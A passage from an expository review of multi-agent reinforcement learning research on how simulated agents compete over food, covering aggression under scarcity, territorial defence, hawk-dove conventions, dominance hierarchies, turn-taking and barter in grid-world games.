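Perception also affects how well agents attack. Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, studied simulated populations that change by mutation and selection, without any reward signal. In their simulation, an attack kills everything in a small area in front of the attacker, which can then eat what the victims were carrying. Agents that could see their surroundings evolved better attacks than agents that couldn't, but they also became better foragers.

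### Does the result hold with newer algorithms?

Other researchers soon saw fighting over food in much larger groups. In the gathering game of *MAgent* (2017), a platform for simulating large numbers of agents, the agents learned to rush to the food first, but tried to kill each other when two came close. Khan, Zhang and colleagues (2018) came closer to testing scarcity in *Scalable Centralized Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradients*. They put 160 pieces of food in the middle of a map and trained either 230 or 630 agents, all sharing one policy. Their algorithm adjusts the policy directly instead of estimating the value of each action, as a deep Q-network does.

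On average, 227 of the 230 agents in the smaller group survived, compared with only 490 of the 630 in the larger one, so the proportion killed rose from about 1% to 22%. The agents near the food rushed to eat it, while those further away started killing other agents. This fits the idea that scarcity leads to violence, but the extra agents also made the map more crowded, which put more potential victims within reach. The rewards also differed from those in Gathering. Agents lost 0.1 for attacking alone and earned 1 for attacking as a group, so they had a reason to attack that was unrelated to food.

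The beam is weaker in some recent environments. In *SocialJax* (2025), a collection of multi-agent games, a player hit by the beam reappears elsewhere on the map. *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) uses a similar rule, moving the player to a random starting point. The attacker gains only the time its rival needs to walk back, so the break-even condition predicts few attacks.

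In the second of these works, agents played Cleanup, in which they must clean a river before apples will grow. They fired less as training went on under every algorithm tested, settling at 50 to 100 shots per episode. But they also cleaned less, although their apples depended on it, so the decline in firing may be partly a general effect of agents no longer acting at random.

The choice of algorithm can change what happens when agents compete for food. Many researchers now use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which learns from an agent's latest experience and then discards it. Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026), in *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, trained agents on the game of Perolat and colleagues, where apples regrow faster near other apples. With deep Q-networks, the agents first stripped the apples and later recovered, as in the original study. With PPO,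 they kept over-harvesting, even after prolonged training and under various settings.

Caftory and colleagues suggest that once every agent is greedy, PPO has only greedy behaviour to learn from. Their experiment concerned harvesting and did not test how scarcity affects the use of the beam, but it is a reason not to assume that results from deep Q-networks will carry over to PPO. The games' names can also be confusing, since Smith, Anthony and Wellman (2021), in *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response*, use "Gathering" for the game of Perolat and colleagues.

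The closest recent reimplementation of the original game is in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026), which used language models to write the agents' policies as computer programs and improve them over three rounds, instead of training neural networks. Ten agents shared the map, apples returned after 25 steps, and two hits removed an agent for 25 steps. When the language models received only the average reward, they wrote elaborate combat routines that wasted actions. When they also received information about equality and peace, they wrote programs that divided the map into territories and never attacked.

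These peaceful programs are consistent with the 2017 result. All ten agents ran the same code, and the language model's task was to raise their average reward. Any apples one copy gained by removing another were lost to the other copy, so attacking didn't raise the average. Even a selfish agent would have had little reason to attack in this game. With ten agents sharing the food evenly, the break-even condition requires the removal to last more than nine times as long as the aiming, so an attacker would have to land both hits within two steps.

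*Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* also uses policies written as programs, with four agents and a fixed delay before apples return. Neither it, Gallego, nor the PPO experiments varied the apple delay and the removal time to see how aggression responds. The evidence that aggression rises with both comes mainly from the small deep Q-networks of 2017. The break-even condition gives a reason to expect the same from any algorithm that learns to aim and gives weight to the apples collected afterward, but PPO agents would have to play the original game across the same range of delays to confirm it.

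## Does a resource that is easier to defend produce less sharing?

In Gathering, apples return after a fixed delay however many the agents eat, so fighting only affects who gets them. In Perolat and colleagues' commons game, agents can also destroy the food supply by eating too much. An agent that leaves apples to regrow may be leaving them for someone else, which gives it a further reason to keep rivals out. The researchers varied how easily agents could exclude rivals, first by letting only one agent use the beam and then by changing the walls around the food.

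### The rules of the commons game

Twelve agents share a map and earn reward only by collecting apples. Each learns independently with its own deep Q-network, and an episode lasts 1,000 steps. Agents can also fire a beam that is five squares wide and reaches 10 or 20 squares, depending on the experiment. One hit removes an agent for 25 steps. The only penalty for firing the beam is lost foraging time.

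An apple's chance of growing back depends on how many others hang within two squares of it.

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowing at each step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Never regrows |
| 1 or 2 | 0.01 | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 | 20 steps |
| 5 or more | 0.1 | 10 steps |

One example is a plus-shaped patch with room for five apples, all within two squares of one another. With three apples left, each of the two empty places has a 0.05 chance of regrowing an apple at each step, so the patch produces 0.1 apples per step on average. With two left, there are three empty places, but the chance falls to 0.01, so the patch produces only 0.03. An agent that has the patch to itself should leave three apples and eat what grows back. With a discount factor of 0.99, and ignoring the end of the episode, that is worth 10 apples, while eating the last three at once is worth about 3.

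Leaving apples uneaten is worth less if a rival may come and strip the patch. If this happens once every 50 steps on average, leaving the three apples is worth 3.4, which is still slightly better than eating them. If it happens every 25 steps, leaving them is worth only 2, and the agent should eat everything now. Keeping rivals out can therefore make it worthwhile to harvest slowly.

### Four measures of a group

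A single agent's reward is a poor measure of the group's state, so Perolat and colleagues defined four group measures, each averaged over episodes. In the definitions, Rᵢ is the number of apples agent i collects in an episode, N is the number of agents, T is the number of steps, and tᵢ is the average step at which agent i collects its apples.

efficiency = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) / T

equality = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ)

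sustainability = (t₁ + t₂ + … + t_N) / N

peace = (N × T − steps that agents spend removed) / T

Efficiency is the group's harvest per step. Sustainability is about 500 if agents collect apples steadily throughout an episode of 1,000 steps, and about 250 if they do so only in the first half. Peace is the average number of agents in play. It is 12 if nobody hits anyone, and every 40 removals in an episode lower it by 1. Peace therefore depends on hits, whereas the measure of aggression in Gathering counted shots.

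Equality compares every agent's harvest with every other's. Suppose four agents collect 25, 5, 5 and 5 apples. The gap between the leader and each of the others is 20, and the formula counts each pair in both directions, so the gaps add up to 120. Dividing by 2 × 4 × 40 gives 0.375, so equality is 0.625. Equality would be 1 if each agent collected 10 apples and 0.25 if one agent collected all 40. It would also be 1 if each agent collected a single apple, so it has to be read alongside efficiency.

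### Collapse and recovery

On an open map, the agents go through three phases of training. The first, the peaceful period, lasts about 900 episodes. Food is plentiful, and the agents learn to head for the areas where apples are densest.

The harvest then collapses because each agent has become so good at finding apples that together they strip the map about halfway through each episode. At the lowest point, they collect less than half as many apples as they did when they moved at random.

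Recovery starts around episode 1,500. When apples are very scarce, agents discover that they can get more by removing a rival. They then learn to attack when apples are less scarce, and later even when apples are fairly abundant. Peace keeps falling, while efficiency and sustainability rise slightly above their original levels.

Perolat and colleagues attribute the recovery to the removals. Removed agents can't eat, so frequent attacks reduce the number of agents harvesting and give the apples time to regrow. For example, if every active agent hit a rival once every 100 steps, an average of 2.4 of the 12 agents would be out of the game at any moment.

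The researchers also trained agents without the beam. These agents often exhausted the apples before the episode ended, and sustainability remained considerably lower. This supports the view that the recovery depended on conflict, but the beam could have helped by taking harvesters out of the game, by letting agents protect the apples they left to regrow, or both. Removing agents at random for the same length of time would show how much of the recovery comes from having fewer harvesters.

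Conflict doesn't protect the food supply in every game. In *In Trust We Survive* (2026), self-interested agents harvest tiles that then need time to recover. Over 30 runs, agents with an added trust mechanism clashed less than agents without it and left substantially more resources on the map. The most destructive clashes occurred when agents all moved into the same depleted areas. Crowding damages the food supply in both games. Agents in the commons game reduce crowding by force, while the trust mechanism seems to reduce it by keeping agents from gathering on the same tiles.

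### One agent with a beam

Perolat and colleagues tested whether an agent would learn to hold a territory by letting only one of the 12 agents use the beam. Defence was unusually low-risk for this agent because no other agent could hit back. In repeated runs, it stayed in a smaller part of the map than the others did and collected more apples. It drove rivals out of its area and generally kept a healthy stock of apples there, while the other 11 stripped most of the rest of the map.

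The armed agent still left most of the map to its rivals and kept them out of only a small area, because keeping all 11 out of the game would have meant hitting one about every two steps, unless it caught several at once. This fits Brown's idea of economic defendability, since a larger territory would have taken more time to guard than its apples were worth.

The apples in the guarded territory may have lasted because the owner could wait to harvest them without losing them to others, or simply because only one agent was eating there. An agent alone on a map also learns to harvest slowly, and the owner of a well-guarded territory is in much the same position.

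### Walls and entrances

In the next experiments, all twelve agents had the beam again, and the apples grew in four regions whose walls varied by map. Each region had one entrance on the first map and three on the second, while the third map had no interior walls. The number and arrangement of the apples stayed the same, so the maps differ in little besides how hard the regions are to defend.

Inequality rose when agents could exclude rivals more easily. An agent can guard a single entrance by watching it, but with three entrances a rival can come through one while the agent watches another. If four agents each held one region and kept the other eight out completely, equality would be 0.33, even if those four collected the same amount.

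Low equality could mean that the same agent wins every time or that different agents win in turn. The researchers therefore followed the agent that had collected the most during the first 1,000 episodes. On the map with single entrances and equally rich regions, its lead lasted a long time but eventually faded. On another single-entrance map, where the apples in one region were closer together and so grew back faster, the other agents never caught up. On the maps with three entrances or no walls, an early lead brought no such advantage.

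Every episode started afresh, so the leader had to take its territory again each time. On the map with equal regions, a slower learner could eventually take a region just as good as the leader's. The other map had only one especially rich region, which probably explains why the lead there lasted. The other agents may have learned to stay away from that region, which would be a concession, but we can't tell from the size of their harvests.

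These experiments are good evidence that easier exclusion makes the division of food less equal. They don't show exactly how much of the effect comes from defence, because walls also make food harder to reach. An agent that happens to start near an entrance could collect more than the others without firing the beam. Running the same maps without the beam would show how much inequality the walls produce by themselves.

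### Why every agent learns to attack

The agents might all prefer fewer attacks and still be unable to bring that about. Perolat and colleagues examined this with a Schelling diagram, which extends the two-player payoff table to larger groups in which everyone chooses between the same two options. The diagram has one curve for each option, showing the average reward for choosing it as the number of other players who choose the second option changes.

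The table gives invented numbers for a group of four agents that choose whether to tag.

| Others who don't tag | Reward for tagging | Reward for not tagging |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 9 | 4 |
| 3 | 12 | 3 |

Tagging brings more reward in every row, so it is the dominant choice. If all four agents tag, each gets 4. If only two tag, each tagger has two non-taggers among the other three agents and gets 9, while each non-tagger has one and gets 4. The average is then 6.5, the highest of any combination. But this arrangement isn't stable, because a non-tagger that started tagging would raise its reward from 4 to 6.

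Perolat and colleagues built their diagram from measured rewards, by mixing policies that used the tagging beam with policies that didn't. After 3,000 episodes of training, tagging was dominant, so the only equilibrium was for everyone to tag. But the group's average reward was highest with seven non-taggers. Some conflict helped the group by limiting the harvest, though self-interest led to more conflict than was useful.

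The effect of replacing a tagger with a non-tagger also changed during training. After 500 episodes, the swap lowered every other agent's reward. After 3,000 episodes, if there were already more than five non-taggers, it helped the remaining taggers and harmed the other non-taggers. A likely reason is that the added non-tagger competes for food in the unguarded areas but can't threaten anyone's territory.

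### When defence takes two agents

Later researchers tested the same kind of harvesting game with other learning algorithms and larger groups. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced a collection of games, including three 16-player versions of Commons Harvest. In Open, the apples lie in the open. In Closed, they are in rooms that one agent can defend. In Partnership, each room has two entrances and takes two agents to defend.

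The table shows the average reward per agent at the end of training, with ranges across three algorithms. Self-interested agents learned from their own rewards, and the agents in the next column learned from the group's average reward.

| Version | Self-interested agents | Agents with shared reward | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 16 | 51–66 | 30 |
| Closed | 51–99 | 17–28 | 0.3 |
| Partnership | 19–21 | 20–45 | 0.2 |

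Self-interested agents in Open collected only about half as much as agents that moved at random. In Closed, where one agent could guard a room, they collected three to six times as much as in Open. The layouts also differ in other ways, since random agents find plenty of apples in Open but hardly ever reach the rooms in Closed. Still, the increase for self-interested agents fits the earlier finding that an agent harvests more slowly when it can keep others out.

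These averages don't show how unequally the agents divided the apples. Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) note in *Melting Pot 2.0*, an expanded version of the collection, that agents could in principle collect just as much with less inequality by taking turns in the rooms. The researchers had never seen agents learn to do this without help. Taking turns would require an agent to leave a room it could defend and trust the next agent not to strip it of apples.

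Self-interested agents did little better in Partnership than in Open, even though two agents could defend a room together. An agent at one entrance depends on its partner to guard the other and to harvest slowly. The game's designers found this kind of trust very difficult to train. When they needed reliable partners for their tests, they penalised agents during training for crossing the middle of a room. The agents learned to treat the middle as a wall, so each guarded one entrance and ate only from its own half, as if it had a separate room.

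### When every agent has a room

Easy defence does not have to produce inequality if there is a similar territory for everyone. In Melting Pot's Territory games, players earn reward by painting walls in their own colour. Two hits from a beam permanently destroy a wall or remove a player for the rest of the episode. In the Rooms version, nine players start in separate rooms. If they all stay in their own rooms, they can divide the map without fighting.

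An invader has to break through walls that would otherwise bring reward, and nobody can rebuild them. It also leaves its own room unguarded. Agapiou and colleagues explain that the neighbours then have a reason to invade that room, which leaves their own rooms exposed. One greedy player can therefore start fighting across the map.

In the original results of *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, two of the three self-interested algorithms scored an average of 236 and 220 per player in Rooms, compared with 77 and 61 on an open map. The third averaged 54 in Rooms and 63 on the open map, so separate rooms didn't guarantee a high score. These averages don't measure how evenly the players divided the walls.

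The maps of Perolat and colleagues had four regions for twelve agents, so some agents had to go without one, whereas in Rooms each player starts with a territory. This suggests that the effect of easy defence on sharing depends on the number of good territories as well as on how easily an agent can hold one.

### Farming without exclusion

*Emergence of Agriculture in an Artificial Society of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Hamon, Sánchez-Fibla and colleagues, 2026) simulates agents that must invest in a resource that others can freely take. The agents can live on wild food, which appears at random and brings little reward. They can also grow a more rewarding crop, but a useless weed displaces it unless they intervene. Each agent learns from its own rewards, using PPO.

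Groups of four agents learned to farm when wild food was scarce and their discount factor was high. They pulled weeds in summer and spread seeds and water in winter. As the crop increased, they moved around less and gathered less wild food. When the researchers later made wild food plentiful again, the agents kept farming.

Farming didn't develop in groups of more than about five agents. The agents have an action for protecting nearby squares, but Hamon and colleagues describe the crop as a resource from which agents cannot exclude one another. They attribute the failure to cheaters, which eat the crop without helping to grow it. If a farmer loses 2 units of reward by working and grows a crop worth 12, and n agents divide the crop evenly, the farmer gains only if its share, 12/n, is greater than 2, so it should farm in a group of five but not in a group of seven.

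Hamon and colleagues recorded how much weeding and watering the most active agent did, and in large groups even that agent did little. The large groups therefore didn't consist of hard-working farmers whose crops were stolen by others. Cheating may have made farming unrewarding before any agent had properly learned it. Crowding could also have made farming harder to discover, since an agent that plants a seed has less chance of seeing the crop ripen before someone eats it.

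Farming survived in groups of up to about ten when agents began each episode where they had finished the last one. It spread further when the researchers copied agents that earned enough, with the same policy, into the next episode and removed those that earned too little. Cheaters could multiply in the same way, but farming still became established, and the population grew towards the limit of 32.

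Hamon and colleagues conclude that copying successful behaviour protects farming against cheaters. But the experiment also eliminated unsuccessful agents and let the group grow gradually, so it doesn't isolate the effect of copying. Farming may have become established while there were still few agents to exploit it.

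## Which of two rivals learns to give way?

When fights are damaging, one of two rivals should back down, but some difference between them has to settle which one. Maynard Smith and Parker distinguished two kinds of difference: those that make one rival stronger or give it more to gain, and those that do neither. They found that even the second kind can settle disputes, provided both rivals can see it clearly.

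### Ownership and its mirror image

Suppose one agent is already at an apple patch when another arrives. Under the ownership convention, which biologists call "bourgeois", the occupant escalates and the newcomer yields. The opposite convention has the occupant yield and the newcomer escalate. Later writers call this one "paradoxical", a word that Maynard Smith and Parker had used for any rule that lets the weaker or less motivated rival win. Their 1976 paper showed that both conventions are stable when the harm from injury exceeds the value of the prize.

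The table uses the earlier example, in which the resource is worth 2 and losing a fight subtracts 6. Each agent is the occupant in half of its contests, and each number is the average payoff to the strategy in its row.

| Strategy | Against the ownership convention | Against the mirror image |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership convention | 1 | −0.5 |
| Mirror image | −0.5 | 1 |
| Always hawk | 0 | 0 |
| Always dove | 0.5 | 0.5 |

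If everyone follows the same convention, every contest pairs a hawk with a dove, so nobody fights. Each agent gets an average payoff of 1, compared with 0.67 in the stable mixture of hawks and doves, and any agent that departs from the convention does worse. Fights occur only when followers of different conventions meet, in half of their contests.

The equal averages depend on agents changing places. If the same agent always reaches the patch first, the ownership convention gives it everything.

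One-sided yielding can also be wasteful when the players would earn more in total if both yielded. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) works through a game of Chicken in which the joint payoff is 12 if both players yield and 9 if only one does. Players who randomize with the equilibrium probabilities average a joint payoff of 9.33, slightly more than under a fixed convention about who yields. A shared random signal that guides both players can raise this average to 10.5, but no equilibrium reaches 12.

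Parker and Rubenstein showed in *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts* that each convention is stable only if the fighting that an animal holds in reserve does enough damage. In the example, if losing a fight subtracted only 1, a newcomer would average 0.5 by challenging an owner and nothing by leaving. Agents whose beams do little harm therefore have little reason to respect possession.

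Maynard Smith and Parker describe an experiment in which a biologist let two male swallowtail butterflies occupy the same hilltop on alternate days. Males normally retreat from an occupied hilltop with little struggle. After two weeks, the biologist released both on the same day, and they had a long, damaging fight. Each had been the occupant, so they could no longer use possession to settle who should leave.

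### Learners that choose whom to visit

If possession doesn't affect strength or value, the two conventions should be equally likely to arise. In nature, though, owners that defend their territories are far more familiar than owners that hand them over. In *Conflict and Convention in Dynamic Networks*, Foley, Forber and colleagues (2018) simulated reinforcement learners to see which convention the learners would reach.

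In each round, every agent visits one other agent, and the visitor and host both choose hawk or dove. In one setting, a hawk that meets a dove earns 1 and the dove earns 0.2. Two doves earn 0.6 each, and two hawks earn nothing.

The learning rule is much simpler than a neural network. An agent has one pair of weights for playing hawk or dove as a host, another pair for playing them as a visitor, and a weight for each agent it could visit. It chooses an option with a probability proportional to that option's weight, apart from occasional random errors. It then updates the weights it has just used:

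new weight = (1 − δ) × old weight + reward

The reward is 0 for any option the agent didn't choose. In the main simulations δ was 0.01, so old experience slowly lost influence. Hosts cannot control who visits them, so only visitors update their weights for choosing partners.

When agents chose whom to visit at random and hosts and visitors faced the same payoffs, half the populations settled on the ownership convention, in which visitors yield, and half on the reverse, in which hosts yield. When agents also learned whom to visit, hosts usually learned to yield. This happened in populations of 20 to 2,000 agents.

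This happens because yielding hosts attract aggressive visitors, and every such visit reinforces the yielding. In a group of 20 agents whose weights all start at 1, a visitor that plays hawk against a dove on the first visit earns 1, which raises its chance of choosing the same host next time from about 5% to 10%. The host earns 0.2, which raises its chance of yielding to its next visitor from 50% to about 55%. If the host had fought, the visitor would have earned nothing and would be no more likely to return.

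At first, this tends to produce a hub, a host that always yields to many visitors that always escalate. A hub also has to visit others, and if it finds another yielding host, it learns to escalate as a visitor while still yielding at home. The rest of the population soon learns this mirror-image convention too. Random errors help hubs find each other. Without errors, populations usually got stuck with a few hubs and many visitors that always escalated.

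Hosts did not regularly learn to defend unless the payoffs strongly favoured fighting at home and yielding away. Foley and colleagues conclude that territorial behaviour is probably common because territories are valuable in themselves, and that a convention for avoiding fights would not be enough to explain it. They acknowledge that their hosts either never lose their homes or can replace them without great loss, and that no agent starves by yielding too often.

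Their model also differs from an apple patch because a host earns 0.2 from every aggressive visitor, so ten visitors bring it 2. In a patch of ten apples, each additional visitor would leave the occupant with less and make yielding less rewarding. The result is therefore weak evidence that agents will give up a limited stock of food.

### Why costly fights lead to dominance

Rivals often differ in strength as well as in who arrived first. Hall, Porter and Dawkins (2019), in *Dominance, Sharing, and Assessment in an Iterated Hawk–Dove Game*, modelled pairs of animals that compete for 1,000 rounds over a resource worth 1. Two doves split it equally. The winner of a fight takes the resource but loses 0.1, and the loser loses 0.2, 0.6 or 1.2, depending on the setting. The model has no owners and no reinforcement learners. The researchers ran tournaments between programmed strategies to find those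 that no other strategy in the tournament could displace.

When both animals knew their chances of winning, only one strategy was stable by itself in all three settings. Two animals that use it share if each would gain more from fighting than from yielding, and still more from sharing. They enforce this with tit for tat, which starts by playing dove and then copies the opponent's last move. Otherwise, the stronger animal escalates, and the weaker one yields unless it can expect to gain from fighting back.

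The table applies the formulas of Hall and colleagues to this strategy. The percentages are the weaker animal's chance of winning a fight.

| Loss from being beaten | Equal sharing | Continual fighting | One-sided yielding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 36–50% | 18–36% | Below 18% |
| 0.6 | 40–50% | Never | Below 40% |
| 1.2 | Never | Never | Always |

Suppose the weaker animal wins 40% of fights. If losing a fight subtracts 0.2, the weaker animal expects to gain 0.24 from fighting, so its threat to fight back is credible. The stronger animal expects 0.46 from fighting and gets 0.5 from sharing, so it shares. If losing subtracts 1.2, the weaker animal expects a fight to leave it 0.36 worse off, so it does better to yield, and the stronger animal can take everything. Damaging fights therefore tend to produce one-sided yielding instead of equal division, because the weaker animal would be worse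 off if it carried out its threat.

Some sharing survived even in the setting with the highest losses from fighting, where a mixture of two simple strategies was also stable. Both strategies repeat a successful choice and change an unsuccessful one, so a pair of animals using them shares in most rounds. Another strategy, Grim, shares until its opponent escalates once, and then escalates in every later round. Strategies that learned about their opponents by fighting therefore did badly in a population of Grim players. The general finding that sharing requires low losses from fighting and opponents of similar strength thus depends partly on which strategies the animals can use.

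Hall and colleagues also studied animals that didn't know their relative strength. These animals started with a probability distribution over their chance of winning and updated it by Bayes' rule after each fight. Under the most successful strategies, animals fought for a limited time and then settled into a stable relationship without fights. Settling took longer when the animals were more evenly matched, because they learned less from each result about who was stronger.

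### Neural networks that form a pecking order

An agent can dominate a rival without being stronger. Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used PPO to train groups of six equally capable agents. In each episode, the agents formed random pairs and played one round of Chicken, choosing either hawk (refuse to yield) or dove (yield). A hawk facing a dove earned 5, and the dove lost 2. Two doves got 0, and two hawks lost 10 each. Each agent had its own neural network and could observe only which opponent it was facing.

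In every sample group that the researchers examined closely, one agent in each pair came to escalate nearly always and the other to yield nearly always. Which agent yielded was arbitrary. The 300 trained groups produced 248 different hierarchies, none of which appeared more than three times. Only 17 of the 248 contained cycles, in which A dominates B, B dominates C, and C dominates A.

The difference between the two sides' aggression depended on the agents knowing whom they were facing, and it shrank as the researchers replaced more of the opponents' identities with random ones. This fits Maynard Smith and Parker's argument that rivals can use even an arbitrary cue if they can read it accurately.

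Theory suggests that memory also affects which hierarchy is best for a group. In Huang and Wu (2022), *Limited Cognitive Abilities and Dominance Hierarchies*, a group whose members can remember enough opponents does best with a complete ranking, which prevents every fight. If each member can remember only one opponent, a small group does best with a single despot to whom all the others yield.

Hierarchies can also outlast the agents that created them. Rachum and colleagues put two trained agents in a group with four untrained ones. The newcomers' relationships with one another then matched the original hierarchy in a median of 80% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance. A newcomer that the trained agents dominate may learn to yield to others as well, which would explain this match.

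This experiment supports the prediction that only one rival learns to yield when fights are heavily penalized, but it gave the agents little opportunity to do anything else. A hawk and a dove earned 3 between them, while two doves earned nothing, so mutual restraint was a poor alternative. The agents also couldn't see what had happened in earlier encounters, so they couldn't tell whose turn it was to yield. A better test would vary the penalty for fighting in a game where sharing was worthwhile.

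### Why learners rarely take turns

Turn-taking would avoid fights without leaving one side permanently worse off. *The Coordination Gap* (Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents learn to take turns in a game with a single prize. Between two and ten agents start at the same distance from the prize and repeatedly choose to move or wait. The episode ends when any agent reaches the prize. An agent that arrives alone earns 100. Agents that arrive together each get a much smaller amount, or nothing if every agent arrives at once.

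The agents learned independently by tabular Q-learning, without a neural network. For n agents, the main measure of turn-taking equals 1 if each agent wins alone once in every n consecutive episodes. The table gives results for agents that could also observe who had won the previous episode, which was enough information to follow a fixed rotation.

| Number of agents | Q-learning | Random actions |
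|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

After training, the agents took turns less well than agents acting at random. Their turn-taking score rose early in training, then fell as they took fewer random actions. In a test with three agents that saw only positions, a deep Q-network scored 0.13, about the same as the table-based learner. That test lasted only 4,721 episodes, so it is weak evidence of what a deep network could learn with more training.

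Ordinary measures of fairness didn't reveal the agents' failure to take turns. With five agents, the lowest total reward was 96% of the highest, but agents can earn similar totals without taking turns. Two agents that each win 50 times in a row have the same totals as two that alternate. The ratio also leaves out agents that earn nothing, so it can stay high even when some agents are excluded.

Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest several reasons for the failure. An agent that waits in one episode benefits only if its rivals wait in later ones, and Q-learning has difficulty connecting the wait to that later benefit, even with a discount factor of 0.999. The rivals are also changing their policies, and all the agents reduce their random exploration at the same time, so they may settle into a bad pattern before they find a rotation.

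People sometimes do better. In earlier experiments that Papadopoulos and colleagues describe, pairs of human players competed for the better of two rewards, and some came close to perfect alternation. Pairs did this more often when the players could see each other approach. In a version of this game for artificial agents, alternation also developed when losses counted for more than gains.

However, loss aversion may put an agent at a disadvantage against a different kind of opponent. *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) tested a loss-averse learner in the Battle of the Sexes, where both players gain by coordinating but each prefers a different outcome. The learner never did better than an opponent of another type. The study does not establish whether this is a general disadvantage.

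*Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests Q-learners with a mediator in two- and four-player Chicken and judges the outcome by the worst-off player's reward. That measure would reveal a player who always loses, but it wouldn't by itself distinguish taking turns from splitting the reward equally every round.

### Giving way to a larger group

Agents can also disagree about which resource to produce. In *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*, Köster, McKee and colleagues (2020) trained 24 deep learning agents in a world with berries of five colours. Each agent earned 2 for eating a berry of its favourite colour and 1 for any other. Agents could replant unripe berries in another colour, and berries ripened faster when more of them were the same colour. An agent that gives up its favourite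 earns half as much per berry, but gains overall if it can eat more than twice as many.

In a long training run, 11 agents preferred red, and three smaller groups of five, four and four preferred other colours. Each group first planted its own favourite. Later the blue group, and then the yellow group, began planting red. Red prevailed although less than half the population preferred it. When four groups were the same size, the agents harvested less and made more use of the beam that removes rivals than when everyone preferred the same colour.

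Strong preferences could partly make up for small numbers. In a contest between groups of 16 and 8, the smaller group could shift planting towards its own colour if its members earned a very high reward for eating it. But a few especially motivated agents weren't enough to lead the rest. Groups did better when all their members had equally strong preferences than when the strength varied around the same average.

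Agents may also settle for an outcome that none of them prefers. When every berry started out yellow, agents that all preferred red left the field yellow. Replanting takes time away from eating, and the first few red berries would have ripened slowly, so no agent had much reason to start.

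## Can agents learn to exchange food when nothing enforces the bargain?

An agent with plenty of one food and none of another can sometimes do better by swapping than by guarding its stock or letting a rival take some. But one side usually has to hand over its food first, and the other may then give nothing back. Whether learning agents overcome this problem depends partly on the game's rules for the exchange.

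### Barter with automatic swaps

Johanson, Hughes and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, created Fruit Market, a grid world of apple and banana trees. Five of the ten players in each episode are Apple Farmers, who always succeed at harvesting a ripe apple tree but have only a 5% chance per step at a banana tree. They get a reward of 8 for eating a banana and only 1 for eating an apple. The other five are Banana Farmers, with the opposite skills and tastes.

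To trade, a player selects one of 18 offers, such as one apple for two bananas. Other players within four squares can see the offer. If two nearby players each offer at least as much as the other wants, the game swaps their fruit in a single step, so neither can take the other's fruit and leave.

Sixteen independent learners quickly learned to trade. When apple trees were twice as common as banana trees, they settled on an exchange rate of three apples for two bananas. The rewards alone didn't determine this rate, since even an Apple Farmer that trades three apples for one banana gives up 3 in reward and gets 8.

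The researchers then replaced the offers with simpler actions. In one version, a player could drop a fruit on the ground, and in another, it could give a fruit to the nearest player. Two players could trade using either action if both of them used it. The agents tried these actions briefly at the start of training and then stopped using them.

### What the simpler actions lacked

Suppose an Apple Farmer with one apple meets a Banana Farmer with one banana, and each decides whether to give its fruit away. The table shows the reward to the player that chooses the row.

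| | Partner gives | Partner keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Give** | 8 | 0 |
| **Keep** | 9 | 1 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. A player gets 1 more by keeping the fruit, whatever the partner does, but both players would get 8 if they both gave. The automatic swap prevents one player from giving while the other keeps, so each player gets 8 if both give or 1 if both keep.

Animals face the same problem. According to *Chimpanzee Autarky*, a study of barter with chimpanzees, the risk that a partner will run off with both goods discourages trade. Barter should be more common when the animal gives up something of little value, expects something much better, and has a partner with a reputation for cooperating. The study also proposes that barter needs norms of ownership, because without them an animal can't safely store goods until it meets a partner.

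The risk of theft doesn't fully explain the failure in Fruit Market. In the standard game, a player that goes 30 steps without eating loses 1 point of reward per step until it eats. When Johanson and colleagues removed this hunger penalty, trade almost disappeared, even though the automatic swap was still available. This is surprising because trained agents in the standard game hardly ever went hungry.

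The hunger penalty matters early in training. Once an agent learns that eating brings reward, it tends to eat each fruit as soon as possible and has nothing left to offer. The penalty gives it a reason to carry a reserve, which it can then trade by chance. Without the penalty, agents carried less than one fruit of each kind on average.

Apple Farmers in the version without hunger also harvested mostly bananas, and did so slowly, so they had few apples to trade. To find out which habit was responsible, the researchers kept the hunger penalty off and stopped players from harvesting their preferred fruit. Trade then developed, but later than in the standard game, so both habits had hindered it.

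Dropping or giving fruit is even harder to discover. An agent that drops an apple can immediately earn reward by picking it back up and eating it. To discover trade, it must leave the apple alone while another agent nearby happens to drop a banana, and then the two must swap places without either taking both fruits. Giving requires fewer steps, but an agent has no reason to give until others have learned to give something back.

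Coordination was difficult even when theft was impossible. In another version, the game swapped fruit automatically, but only if two offers matched exactly. Agents traded little or nothing in 4 of 14 settings. Johanson and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic swap takes the place of conventions such as private property and leaves open how they arise.

### The Trading Game

*Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Garbus and Pollack, 2023; published in *Artificial Life* in 2024) introduces the Trading Game, a world with no offers and no automatic swaps. Four agents collect two foods, fruits and greens. Fruits grow in the two left-hand corners of the map and greens in the two right-hand corners, with five units in each patch.

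An agent can move in four directions, stand still, pick up all the fruits or all the greens on its square, or put down half a unit of either. It has no action for attacking or trading. At every step, it automatically eats 0.1 units of each food it is carrying. It earns a reward of 1 if it eats both foods in that step and 0.1 if it eats only one.

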